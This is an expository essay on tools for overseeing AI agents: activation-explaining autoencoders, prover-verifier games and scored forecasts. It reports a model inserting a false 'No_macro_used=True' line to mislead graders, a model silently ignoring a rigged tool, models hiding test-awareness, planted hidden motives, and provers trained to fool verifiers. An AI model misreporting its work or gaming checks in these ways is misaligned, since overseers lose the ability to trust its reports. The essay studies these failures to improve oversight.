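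Even when the concepts are available, they do not always show whether the decoder's explanation is right. When Llama refuses requests such as how to build a bomb, it usually cites the user's safety. The decoder gave legal liability as the reason in about half of 50 such cases. In 48 of the 50, one of the most active concepts concerned "legal or formal contexts", but the concept's full description also covers full stops and references to future events, so its activity is not strong evidence for the decoder's explanation.

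A second case is more convincing. Llama often gets decimal comparisons wrong and answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Other researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, whereas no such experiment supports the explanation of the refusals.

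### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's method uses the activation itself, rather than prediction, as the training target. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English.

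The system consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model they explain. The verbalizer takes a single activation h, a long list of numbers from one layer at one token, and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to that point, reads z and nothing else, and outputs its estimate of h, written AR(z). Training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

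where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and the average runs over many activations and the explanations written for them.

In each training step, the verbalizer explains a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from those explanations. The reconstructor is trained to reduce its error directly, as in ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through its choice of words. Its reward for an explanation is −‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that gave the most accurate reconstructions.

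The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the autoencoder's error and V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L were 0.15 and V were 0.5, the fraction would be 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require z to be readable, or the ordinary meaning of its words to have anything to do with h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text leading up to each activation and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The two models first train on these descriptions, and a penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbalizer's wording close to them. Some early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text, although reconstruction had improved. In runs with the warm start, tests found little sign that the two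 models were using a private code.

The SmartVault example is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the warm start, which teaches the verbalizer to write what an onlooker would guess about the model. But the warm start alone brings the fraction of variance explained to only 0.3 or 0.4. At least part of the later rise should come from information that the onlooker's guesses left out, which is a reason to hope that the verbalizer does more than simulate the onlooker.

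### What audits found with them

The case closest to the approval problem involved Claude Mythos Preview. In training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. An approver who read only the script would have seen a claim that no macro was used. Nothing the model wrote explained why it added the line, but the autoencoder's explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

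In another case, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. The explanations mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

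The autoencoders have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began, often when nothing in the text plausibly suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

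Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in 16% of runs of an evaluation of destructive coding, the explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The rate was 26% on a well-known programming benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Anthropic also ran an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors without access to the training data found it 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

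### Useful explanations full of false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many confabulations, which are specific claims that are false or unsupported by the source. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, while the explanations became more informative.

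Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more useful information, but an index of confabulation and writing defects also rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text the explained model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

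The same explanations were highly informative. A judge given only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. It also correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about properties such as the text's topic, tense and sentiment.

One example shows how both can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's explanation gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but a reader would correctly gather that the text reveals somebody's real name, and "Ellzell" is close enough to "Grizzell" that it may well have helped the reconstructor.

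The judge behind the 76 to 93% figure checked claims against the source text, so it could count a correct remark about what the model expected to come next as unsupported. The figure therefore doesn't show that most of what the explanations conveyed about the models was false. The two groups used different models and judges, which may be why one found a flat rate of confabulation and the other a rising one. Both agree that the writing deteriorates and that individual claims can be unreliable even when the reconstruction score is good.

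### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this from the training target. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs enough information to identify it, but not a description of what it does. They imagine an explanation that links an internal state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If the second part were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

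They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. Researchers had found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the feature had not played the role the researchers thought it did, the swap should not have produced that answer.

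Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the explanations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The new line ended with the intended rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty and adjusted the activation in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

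Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link, but they argue that the evidence came from altering the model and observing its behaviour, and that the reconstruction score added nothing to it. They also doubt that the edits show which kind of state the researchers changed, since a belief about reward and a plain disposition towards even numbers might respond to them the same way.

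This weakens Anthropic's advice to treat the explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. The advice works well for explanations involving rhymes or faulty training data. But with a hidden motive, there may be no independent evidence to check the explanation against, and finding hidden motives is a large part of the tool's purpose. The argument does not show that explanations of motives are usually wrong. In the auditing game, where researchers knew the motive because they had planted it, the autoencoder sometimes led to the right answer.

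*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying and describing on one of the released autoencoders. The reconstructor was used to score each candidate explanation against the real activation, which no approver would have. The right explanation scored higher than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the true version scored higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That test used 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with chance.

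In one of his examples, a user asks about trademark compliance, and the false version changes "trademark" to "copyright". Across the experiment, false edits of this size increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as the angle between the lists of numbers. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Training on reconstruction would therefore discourage accurate rewording more than small false edits.

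All the false claims in Denamganaï's results were about the content of the conversation, so the results do not show how well an autoencoder describes plans or intentions. But whether to approve the clean-up can depend on a single word. "The agent saw that the billing program used these records last week" would probably allow about as good a reconstruction as the same sentence with "last decade."

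### A richer reward

Lek and colleagues propose changing what the reconstructor has to do. Ordinary reconstruction asks for a single best guess, and some useful information does not improve a single guess. Suppose that every activation has length 1 and that H stands for the activations an explanation leaves open. The best guess u, also of length 1, then has an expected error of

average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2‖μ‖

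where μ is the average of those activations. Imagine that an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this to "east or west" has removed half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as the four directions did, so the error stays at 2 and the explanation earns nothing.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" now lets the reconstructor choose east, so the verbalizer earns reward for it. Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many levels of noise, from an almost clean copy to one that is nearly all noise.

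| Model explained | Autoencoder | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rerun of the original method | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Rerun of the original method | 77.8% | 84.2% |
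| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Rerun of the original method | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

In all three models, Flow-NLA produced fewer confabulations than the original method and was about as informative, which suggests that explanations can be useful with fewer false claims. But well over half the claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because rewarding an explanation for narrowing down the activation more precisely is still rewarding it for identifying the activation.

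### What an approver can safely use

For the clean-up, an approver should read such an explanation as a suggestion about where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often accurate than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur from one token to the next. So if an autoencoder's explanations, taken at several points while the agent was choosing its command, repeatedly mention that something still uses the records, that theme is worth following up. A claim that a particular program read the records on a particular day should carry little weight until someone has checked it against the access log.

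Claims about the agent's motives need a different check. If the explanations suggest that the agent expects the approver to overlook the billing program, developers can name the program in the approval request and see whether the agent still proposes the clean-up. A change in behaviour would support the claim without proving it.

An explanation that mentions no danger does not show that an action is safe. In one Anthropic test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. Even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The method also produces about 500 tokens of explanation for each token it examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

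A hint from the explainer can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose, as before, that 20 of every 100 proposed clean-ups carry a risk of 0.3 and the other 80 carry a risk of 0.05. In this invented example, the explanations hint that the records are in use for 60% of the dangerous clean-ups and 20% of the safer ones. The average risk is then about 0.16 for proposals with the hint and 0.08 for those without it. Both are below the approver's limit of 0.2, so the hint alone should not change any decision. But if the approver opens the access log whenever the hint appears, and the log settles whether the records are in use, 28 checks per hundred proposals will stop 12 of the 20 dangerous clean-ups. The other eight will go through, as they would have without the explainer.

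## Training the explainer to be checkable by a weaker reader

Training for legibility aims to produce explanations that an approver can check. With such an explanation, the approver would not need to know why the agent proposed the clean-up, just as mathematicians accept a valid proof without asking how its author found it. Clear writing alone is not enough, because it makes bad proposals easier to accept as well as good ones. It should also be hard to produce a convincing explanation for a wrong conclusion.

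### The prover-verifier game

Computer scientists study this combination as interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. A verifier can have just one of these properties, since accepting everything makes it complete and rejecting everything makes it sound.

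*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for training neural networks. The verifier earns reward for the correct answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier outputs yes, even if the correct answer is no. The prover therefore gains by helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and by misleading it when the correct answer is no, so the verifier can rely only on messages it can check.

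In one test, the verifier had to determine whether a small picture made of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the picture, but the prover could send it a message. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus. When there was no plus, the prover sent the position of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and output "no".

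For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a second pair in which the prover always argued for the correct answer. They then froze both verifiers and trained new provers to fool them. The verifier from the cooperative pair accepted every false case, because its training had never required it to check the prover's claims. The verifier from the game was almost always right when it accepted a case. An explainer that has always been helpful would therefore be a poor choice for training an approver who may later face a misleading one.

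The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, including patterns that give away the false cases, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If the verifier commits first, it can choose a rule that only a real proof will satisfy, and the prover has to supply real proofs. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier picks its rule first, before it sees the particular problem, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound arrangements. These are Stackelberg equilibria with the verifier as leader, meaning that the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's rule, and the verifier chooses the rule knowing the prover will do so. The proof assumes that the verifier, with all its limits, can follow at least one complete and sound rule.

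### A training round on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school word problems with known answers. The prover now wrote a whole solution, and the verifier scored how likely it was to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

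The prover has two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. Each round goes as follows:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, written by the original prover and by the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
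2. A fresh copy of the prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier, in both roles.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Samples from this prover then go into the training data for the next verifier.

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of several solutions, and the procedure subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score V to get V′. A solution with V′ of zero or less earns the prover a reward of −1. A solution with a positive V′ earns +V′ if it fits the role and −V′ if it doesn't. The helpful prover therefore earns −1 for an unconvincing solution, whether or not the solution is correct.

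The researchers also tried a reward that checked the role first, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, and a very small classifier could tell them apart. A verifier trained on such data can do well by recognising the style, without learning to find mistakes. Under the main reward, the same classifier could barely tell the two kinds of solution apart by the last round.

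The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives two wrong solutions to the same problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss the second mistake, because every multiplication is correct.

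The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of that power made training unstable and the solutions nonsensical. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read, though the answers were often right. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause of these failures, but they suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

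The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of weights. A developer who trained an explainer this way would be deploying a model that had also been trained to deceive checkers under a different prompt. The spillover experiments with shared weights are a reason not to rely on the prompt to keep the two roles separate. Training the sneaky role in a separate model seems safer.

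### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became good at the problems but began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

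In the main human test of the game, 75 paid workers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they made 15,983 judgements in total. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

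The wrong solutions in that test were ordinary mistakes by the helpful prover, the original model and the model trained only for correctness. None came from the sneaky prover. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors as its training progressed. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. There is thus fair evidence that the game makes honest work easier for people to check, but the pilot is weak evidence against it helping people resist an explainer that has learned to mislead.

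Training for legibility also improved accuracy less than training on correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover achieved about half of the improvement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy on the school problems at about 60%, against 80% for training on correctness alone.

Reasoning models trained since then still show some of this tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave the first part of a model's reasoning to a much weaker model and asked it to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the weak model's accuracy. Of the 12 open models they tested on mathematics, science and logic, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was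 among the three most accurate, came first, and the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the weak model was only −0.39. Brevity was a poor guide to usefulness, as Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest reasoning and came last. A developer can't assume that a strong agent's own reasoning will be legible, but some strong models do write reasoning that weaker ones can follow.

### Separating the solver from the translator

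In OpenAI's game, one model has to both find the answer and present it in a checkable form. Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing the work, so that a first model solves the problem without constraints on its reasoning and a second turns the result into a readable proof. They expected this to reduce the loss of accuracy. They also worried that pressure on the first model's reasoning could lead it to hide its intentions.

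Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver corresponds to the agent and the translator to the independent explainer, except that the translator works on a finished solution rather than a proposed action.

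The game has two translators. The first, which Kim and Lee call the faithful translator, has to keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. "Answer-preserving" is a more accurate name, because nothing requires this translator to match what drove the solver's reasoning. The second, the sneaky translator, also sees the correct answer and has to write a convincing solution that ends in a different answer.

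For a problem x, let s be the solver's solution, y the correct answer, τ(s) the answer-preserving translation and τ′(s, y) the sneaky one. The verifier's output v is a number from 0 to 1. Let c be 1 when a solution's final answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, and let k be 1 when the translation keeps the solver's answer. The verifier tries to minimise the average of

½ · [ loss(v(τ), c(τ)) + loss(v(τ′), c(τ′)) ]

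where the loss is zero only when the verifier's output equals c. The translators try to maximise the average of

½ · [ r(v(τ), k) + r(v(τ′), 1 − c(τ′)) ]

The reward r(v, q) is higher for any translation that does its assigned job (q = 1) than for any that doesn't. Among translations that do their job, the reward increases with the verifier score.

The first translator's reward depends on k and not on c. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator should still keep it, and still earns a higher reward when the verifier believes it. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier.

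### What the theorem assumes

According to Kim and Lee's Theorem 1, when the verifier commits first, the players are at an equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold: the first translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts the first translator's translation whenever that answer is correct, and the verifier gives a score of 0 to every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

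The main step of the proof shows that the verifier cannot give a wrong solution a score above 0 at an equilibrium. If it did, the sneaky translator could improve its reward by submitting that solution, and the verifier would make an error. But the verifier chooses its rule knowing how the translators will respond, and a rule with no errors is available, so it would choose that rule instead.

The proof assumes that a rule with no errors is available, because a perfect classifier would be one. This is a very large assumption for a limited checker. A verifier that could tell right answers from wrong ones on every problem would not need the translator, because it could check the final number alone. If the translator wrote only the solver's answer, such as "Answer: 168", and the verifier accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, all the conditions of the theorem would hold without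 any explanation.

The theorem would still be informative for a weaker verifier that could reject every wrong solution and accept right ones written in some suitable form. Anil and colleagues assume something closer to this. In their example, the verifier sees only part of an image and cannot find the plus in it, but can recognise one when given the location. A developer would want to know whether a small language model, or an approver with ten minutes, can likewise reject wrong solutions and accept suitably written right ones for a given kind of problem. Kim and Lee's proof does not address this.

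### The experiment

Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 school mathematics problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. They trained the translators and verifier for eight rounds and tested on another 1,024 problems.

The base model solved 9.6% of the test problems. After training, the solver reached 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee's own version of the single-prover game reached 22.3%. Separating solving from translating therefore removed almost all the loss of accuracy.

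This test was easier than the results make it seem. The translator's prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could keep the answer largely by copying it. The comparison with the single-prover game is also uneven. The single prover had to write its proof without first working through the problem, and Kim and Lee say that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. Their version of the game also differed from OpenAI's in several other ways, and they stopped it after four rounds. The experiment does show that a translator need not damage the answers it is given, which is useful in an explainer, though perhaps not surprising.

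Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so their paper does not show that the translations were easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they print some samples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. The translator from the last round gave yesterday's 42, calculated today's 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

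The sneaky translator from the same round gave the same two steps and then wrote "Answer: 126 books". The two solutions are nearly identical except for the last number, and both omit the addition that would show which is right, so a reader has to do it. The translator's first, much wordier version had included the addition. One sample can't establish a trend, but in this case the training shortened the solution by removing the step that most needed checking.

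### When the solver is wrong

On the test problems, the solver was wrong 43% of the time, so it matters what the translator learns to do with a wrong answer. The reward Kim and Lee used in practice differs from the one in the theorem and seems to include a safeguard. For each solution, the translator writes four versions. The procedure takes the verifier's score for each, subtracts the average of the four and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a normalised score v′. The answer-preserving translator's reward is then

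- −2 if the version changes the solver's answer
- −2 if it keeps the answer but v′ is zero or less
- +v′ if it keeps the answer, v′ is positive and the solver was right
- −v′ if it keeps the answer, v′ is positive and the solver was wrong.

The last line looks like a penalty for making a wrong answer convincing. To check whether it works that way, suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer, and the verifier gives them a 98%, 88%, 50% and 12% chance of being correct. The procedure converts these to log odds of roughly 4, 2, 0 and −2, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

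| Verifier's estimate | v′ | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 88% | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 50% | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| 12% | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the two convincing versions still earn more than the two unconvincing ones. The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. The version at 98% is 0.14 above its comparison average, the one at 88% is 1.33 above, and the other two are each 0.74 below. Training therefore makes both convincing accounts of the wrong answer more frequent, especially the moderately convincing one.

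This holds for any set of scores. With four versions, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, which it reaches when one version scores above the other three and those three tie. The penalty for a convincing account of a wrong answer is therefore always smaller than the flat penalty of 2 for an unconvincing one. A translator would also get −2 if it corrected the mistake, or if it explained the faulty reasoning plainly enough for the verifier to reject it.

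OpenAI's reward has a similar shape, but it does not divide by the standard deviation. A wrong solution far enough above the average can therefore earn less than the flat −1, so the penalty can sometimes deter convincing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee could get the same effect by reducing the flat penalty for unconvincing accounts of wrong answers, or by rewarding those accounts. The translator would then learn to sound less sure when it could tell that the solver was wrong. Kim and Lee did not report how convincing the verifier found the translations of wrong answers after training.

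This training could weaken the separation between explainer and approver. The translator's reward uses the verifier's assessment of whether a solution is right, which is the same kind of assessment the approver will make, although it does not use the approver's decision itself. The only safeguard against the translator learning to persuade is the verifier's training on misleading solutions, which teaches it to reject them. If the verifier is easy to fool, an explainer trained this way could end up much like an agent that explains its own actions.

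Learned verifiers can be easy to fool when something searches for their mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested a deliberately shallow verifier that judged short programs by their instructions, without running them. The verifier's soundness score fell from 1.00 to 0.13 as the search grew from 1 candidate to 2,048. A verifier that runs the programs would keep a score of 1.00 however long the search. OpenAI's verifiers were much better than the shallow one, and separately trained sneaky provers needed more and more steps to beat them in later rounds. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

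### An argument the agent never used

Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on the final answer. The translator can therefore replace a confused solution with a better argument for the same answer. This is harmless or even helpful in mathematics, and it is consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility, under which a reader can check whether a solution is right regardless of how the model reached it.

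The same freedom is riskier when the explainer is describing an action. Suppose the agent proposed the clean-up because deleting data had earned it reward in training, and the explainer writes that the law no longer requires the company to keep the records. That may be a good reason to delete them, if the approver can confirm it, but it doesn't help the approver predict what the agent will propose next week for records the company must still keep. The explanation also leaves out the billing program, which the agent may have seen in the logs and disregarded. Only training for accuracy about the agent would reward the explainer for reporting that.

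A legible account can help the approver make this one decision even if they learn little about the agent from it. That may be the more useful kind of account for a single irreversible command, provided someone can define what counts as a correct command.

### What could count as correct for an action

In school mathematics, a solution is correct if its final number matches the answer key. Every version of the game described so far needs that key to train the verifier and reward the provers. Researchers have begun to apply the game outside mathematics, mostly to problems that also have some kind of key. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalised the game to several kinds of exchange and tested it with language models on code validation. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applied it to classification, building on a version in which the verifier can also answer "don't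 know". That option would suit an approver who can ask for more information.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) keeps the exchange between prover and verifier but drops the training. One model answers a graduate-level science question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A smaller model challenges the weakest claim, then accepts, rejects or challenges again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the checker accepted 77% of answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers. Breaking an argument into small claims does not help a checker that cannot judge them. On a harder set of questions, with weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were sometimes no more likely to be correct than the others, or even less likely.

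The closest work to approving an agent's actions is on code changes, where "correct" can be defined as passing a set of tests. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to review code changes by an agent, GPT-5.4. The reviewers were from earlier or smaller model tiers than the agent. Of the agent's 154 attempts, 101 failed hidden tests, most often because the agent had left something out.

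One task was to make a lookup in Django, a web framework, reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a check that the value was one of those two, and a test for the check. The change was short, clear and in the right place. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still accepted 1. Nothing in the agent's account, however easy to follow, would have led a reader to the problem.

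Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers better-organised but unchecked evidence, which listed the changes, the requirements and anything that might be missing. On a set of 32 attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty changes with this evidence but also rejected 86% of the good ones. It rejected more changes overall but was not much better at telling good from faulty. With results from the official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more faulty changes and rejected fewer good ones, and two of them classified all 122 remaining attempts correctly. A change counted as correct if it passed those same tests, so the reviewers had almost been given the answer, and Guo and colleagues present this result as an upper limit on what review could achieve.

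In real use there are no official tests, so the researchers had a separate model write tests. They kept only those that failed on the old code, because passing such a test would mean the change had done something. Together with automatic checks for errors in the code, these tests caught 76% of faulty changes but rejected 66% of good ones. This suggests that setting out a clear argument is easier for an explainer than finding a claim in it that someone can test independently.

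Some formats at least make such claims explicit. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a template for judging whether two code changes are equivalent. For every test, the model must state whether each change will pass and trace the program steps that lead to that result. A reviewer could then run the test to check the prediction. An agent's own checks can be unreliable. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude agents wrote programs for checking the output of other software, and some of these programs were faulty although the agents' own checks had passed. One comparison had succeeded because the file names were wrong and it compared no files. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that a check counts as evidence only if the agent cannot influence it.

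For the clean-up, "correct" could mean that specific claims are true according to the company's records, such as "no program has read these records in the past 90 days". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a person can conclude from such checks. In its example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule contains any conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, checking a requirement at random exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is.

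If ten programs might use the old records and only the billing program does, a single random check has a one in ten chance of finding it, so the approver may as well check all ten. But if only one of thousands of log entries matters, random checks would nearly always miss it, and the approver would need the explainer to point to it.

More checks also mean more chances for human error. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for true claims multiplies the chances that each check goes well. If the approver carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and the explainer always answers adequately, a review with ten checks is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of accepting a true claim. A careful approver can therefore fail on a long list of easy checks, just as they can on one difficult proof. The approach also tests only the claims that the explainer chose to make, so the company may regret a clean-up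 even if all of those claims were true.

To train an explainer on whole actions, developers could build practice databases and decide in advance which programs depend on which records, which would give them an answer key. A helpful explainer would argue for the safe commands, a sneaky one would argue for the harmful ones, and a small verifier would learn to tell them apart. What the explainer learned would then have to carry over to real databases, where the dependencies aren't known in advance. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this kind of transfer, but they trained on a single set of school problems and did not test it.

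Even a perfect record of what happened in real databases would not show which approvals were right. A clean-up with a 0.3 chance of destroying needed records turns out well seven times in ten, so approving it would usually look correct from the result, even though an approver who accepts only risks below 0.2 should always refuse it. Completeness and soundness apply to claims that are either true or false, but this approver needs to know how likely the damage is.

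## Training the explainer to predict consequences and scoring it later

An explainer can state that likelihood directly by predicting what will happen if the command runs and giving a probability, such as "If this clean-up runs, there is a 0.3 chance that someone will need a deleted record within 90 days." The approver's limit is 0.2, so they refuse. If the forecast had been 0.05, the clean-up would have run, someone would have checked 90 days later whether anyone had needed a deleted record, and the training procedure would have scored the forecast against the answer. This scoring doesn't require anyone to know why the agent proposed the command or to write an answer key in advance. The agent's reward still depends only on the approver's judgement at the time, but what the explainer learns from outcomes can influence that judgement and so bring back some reward hacking.

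### Scores that reward honesty

Let p be the probability the explainer reports, and let y be 1 if the loss happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier loss is (p − y)², and a forecaster's Brier score is the average of its Brier losses, so lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the explainer believes the probability is q. Its expected loss from reporting p is

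q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

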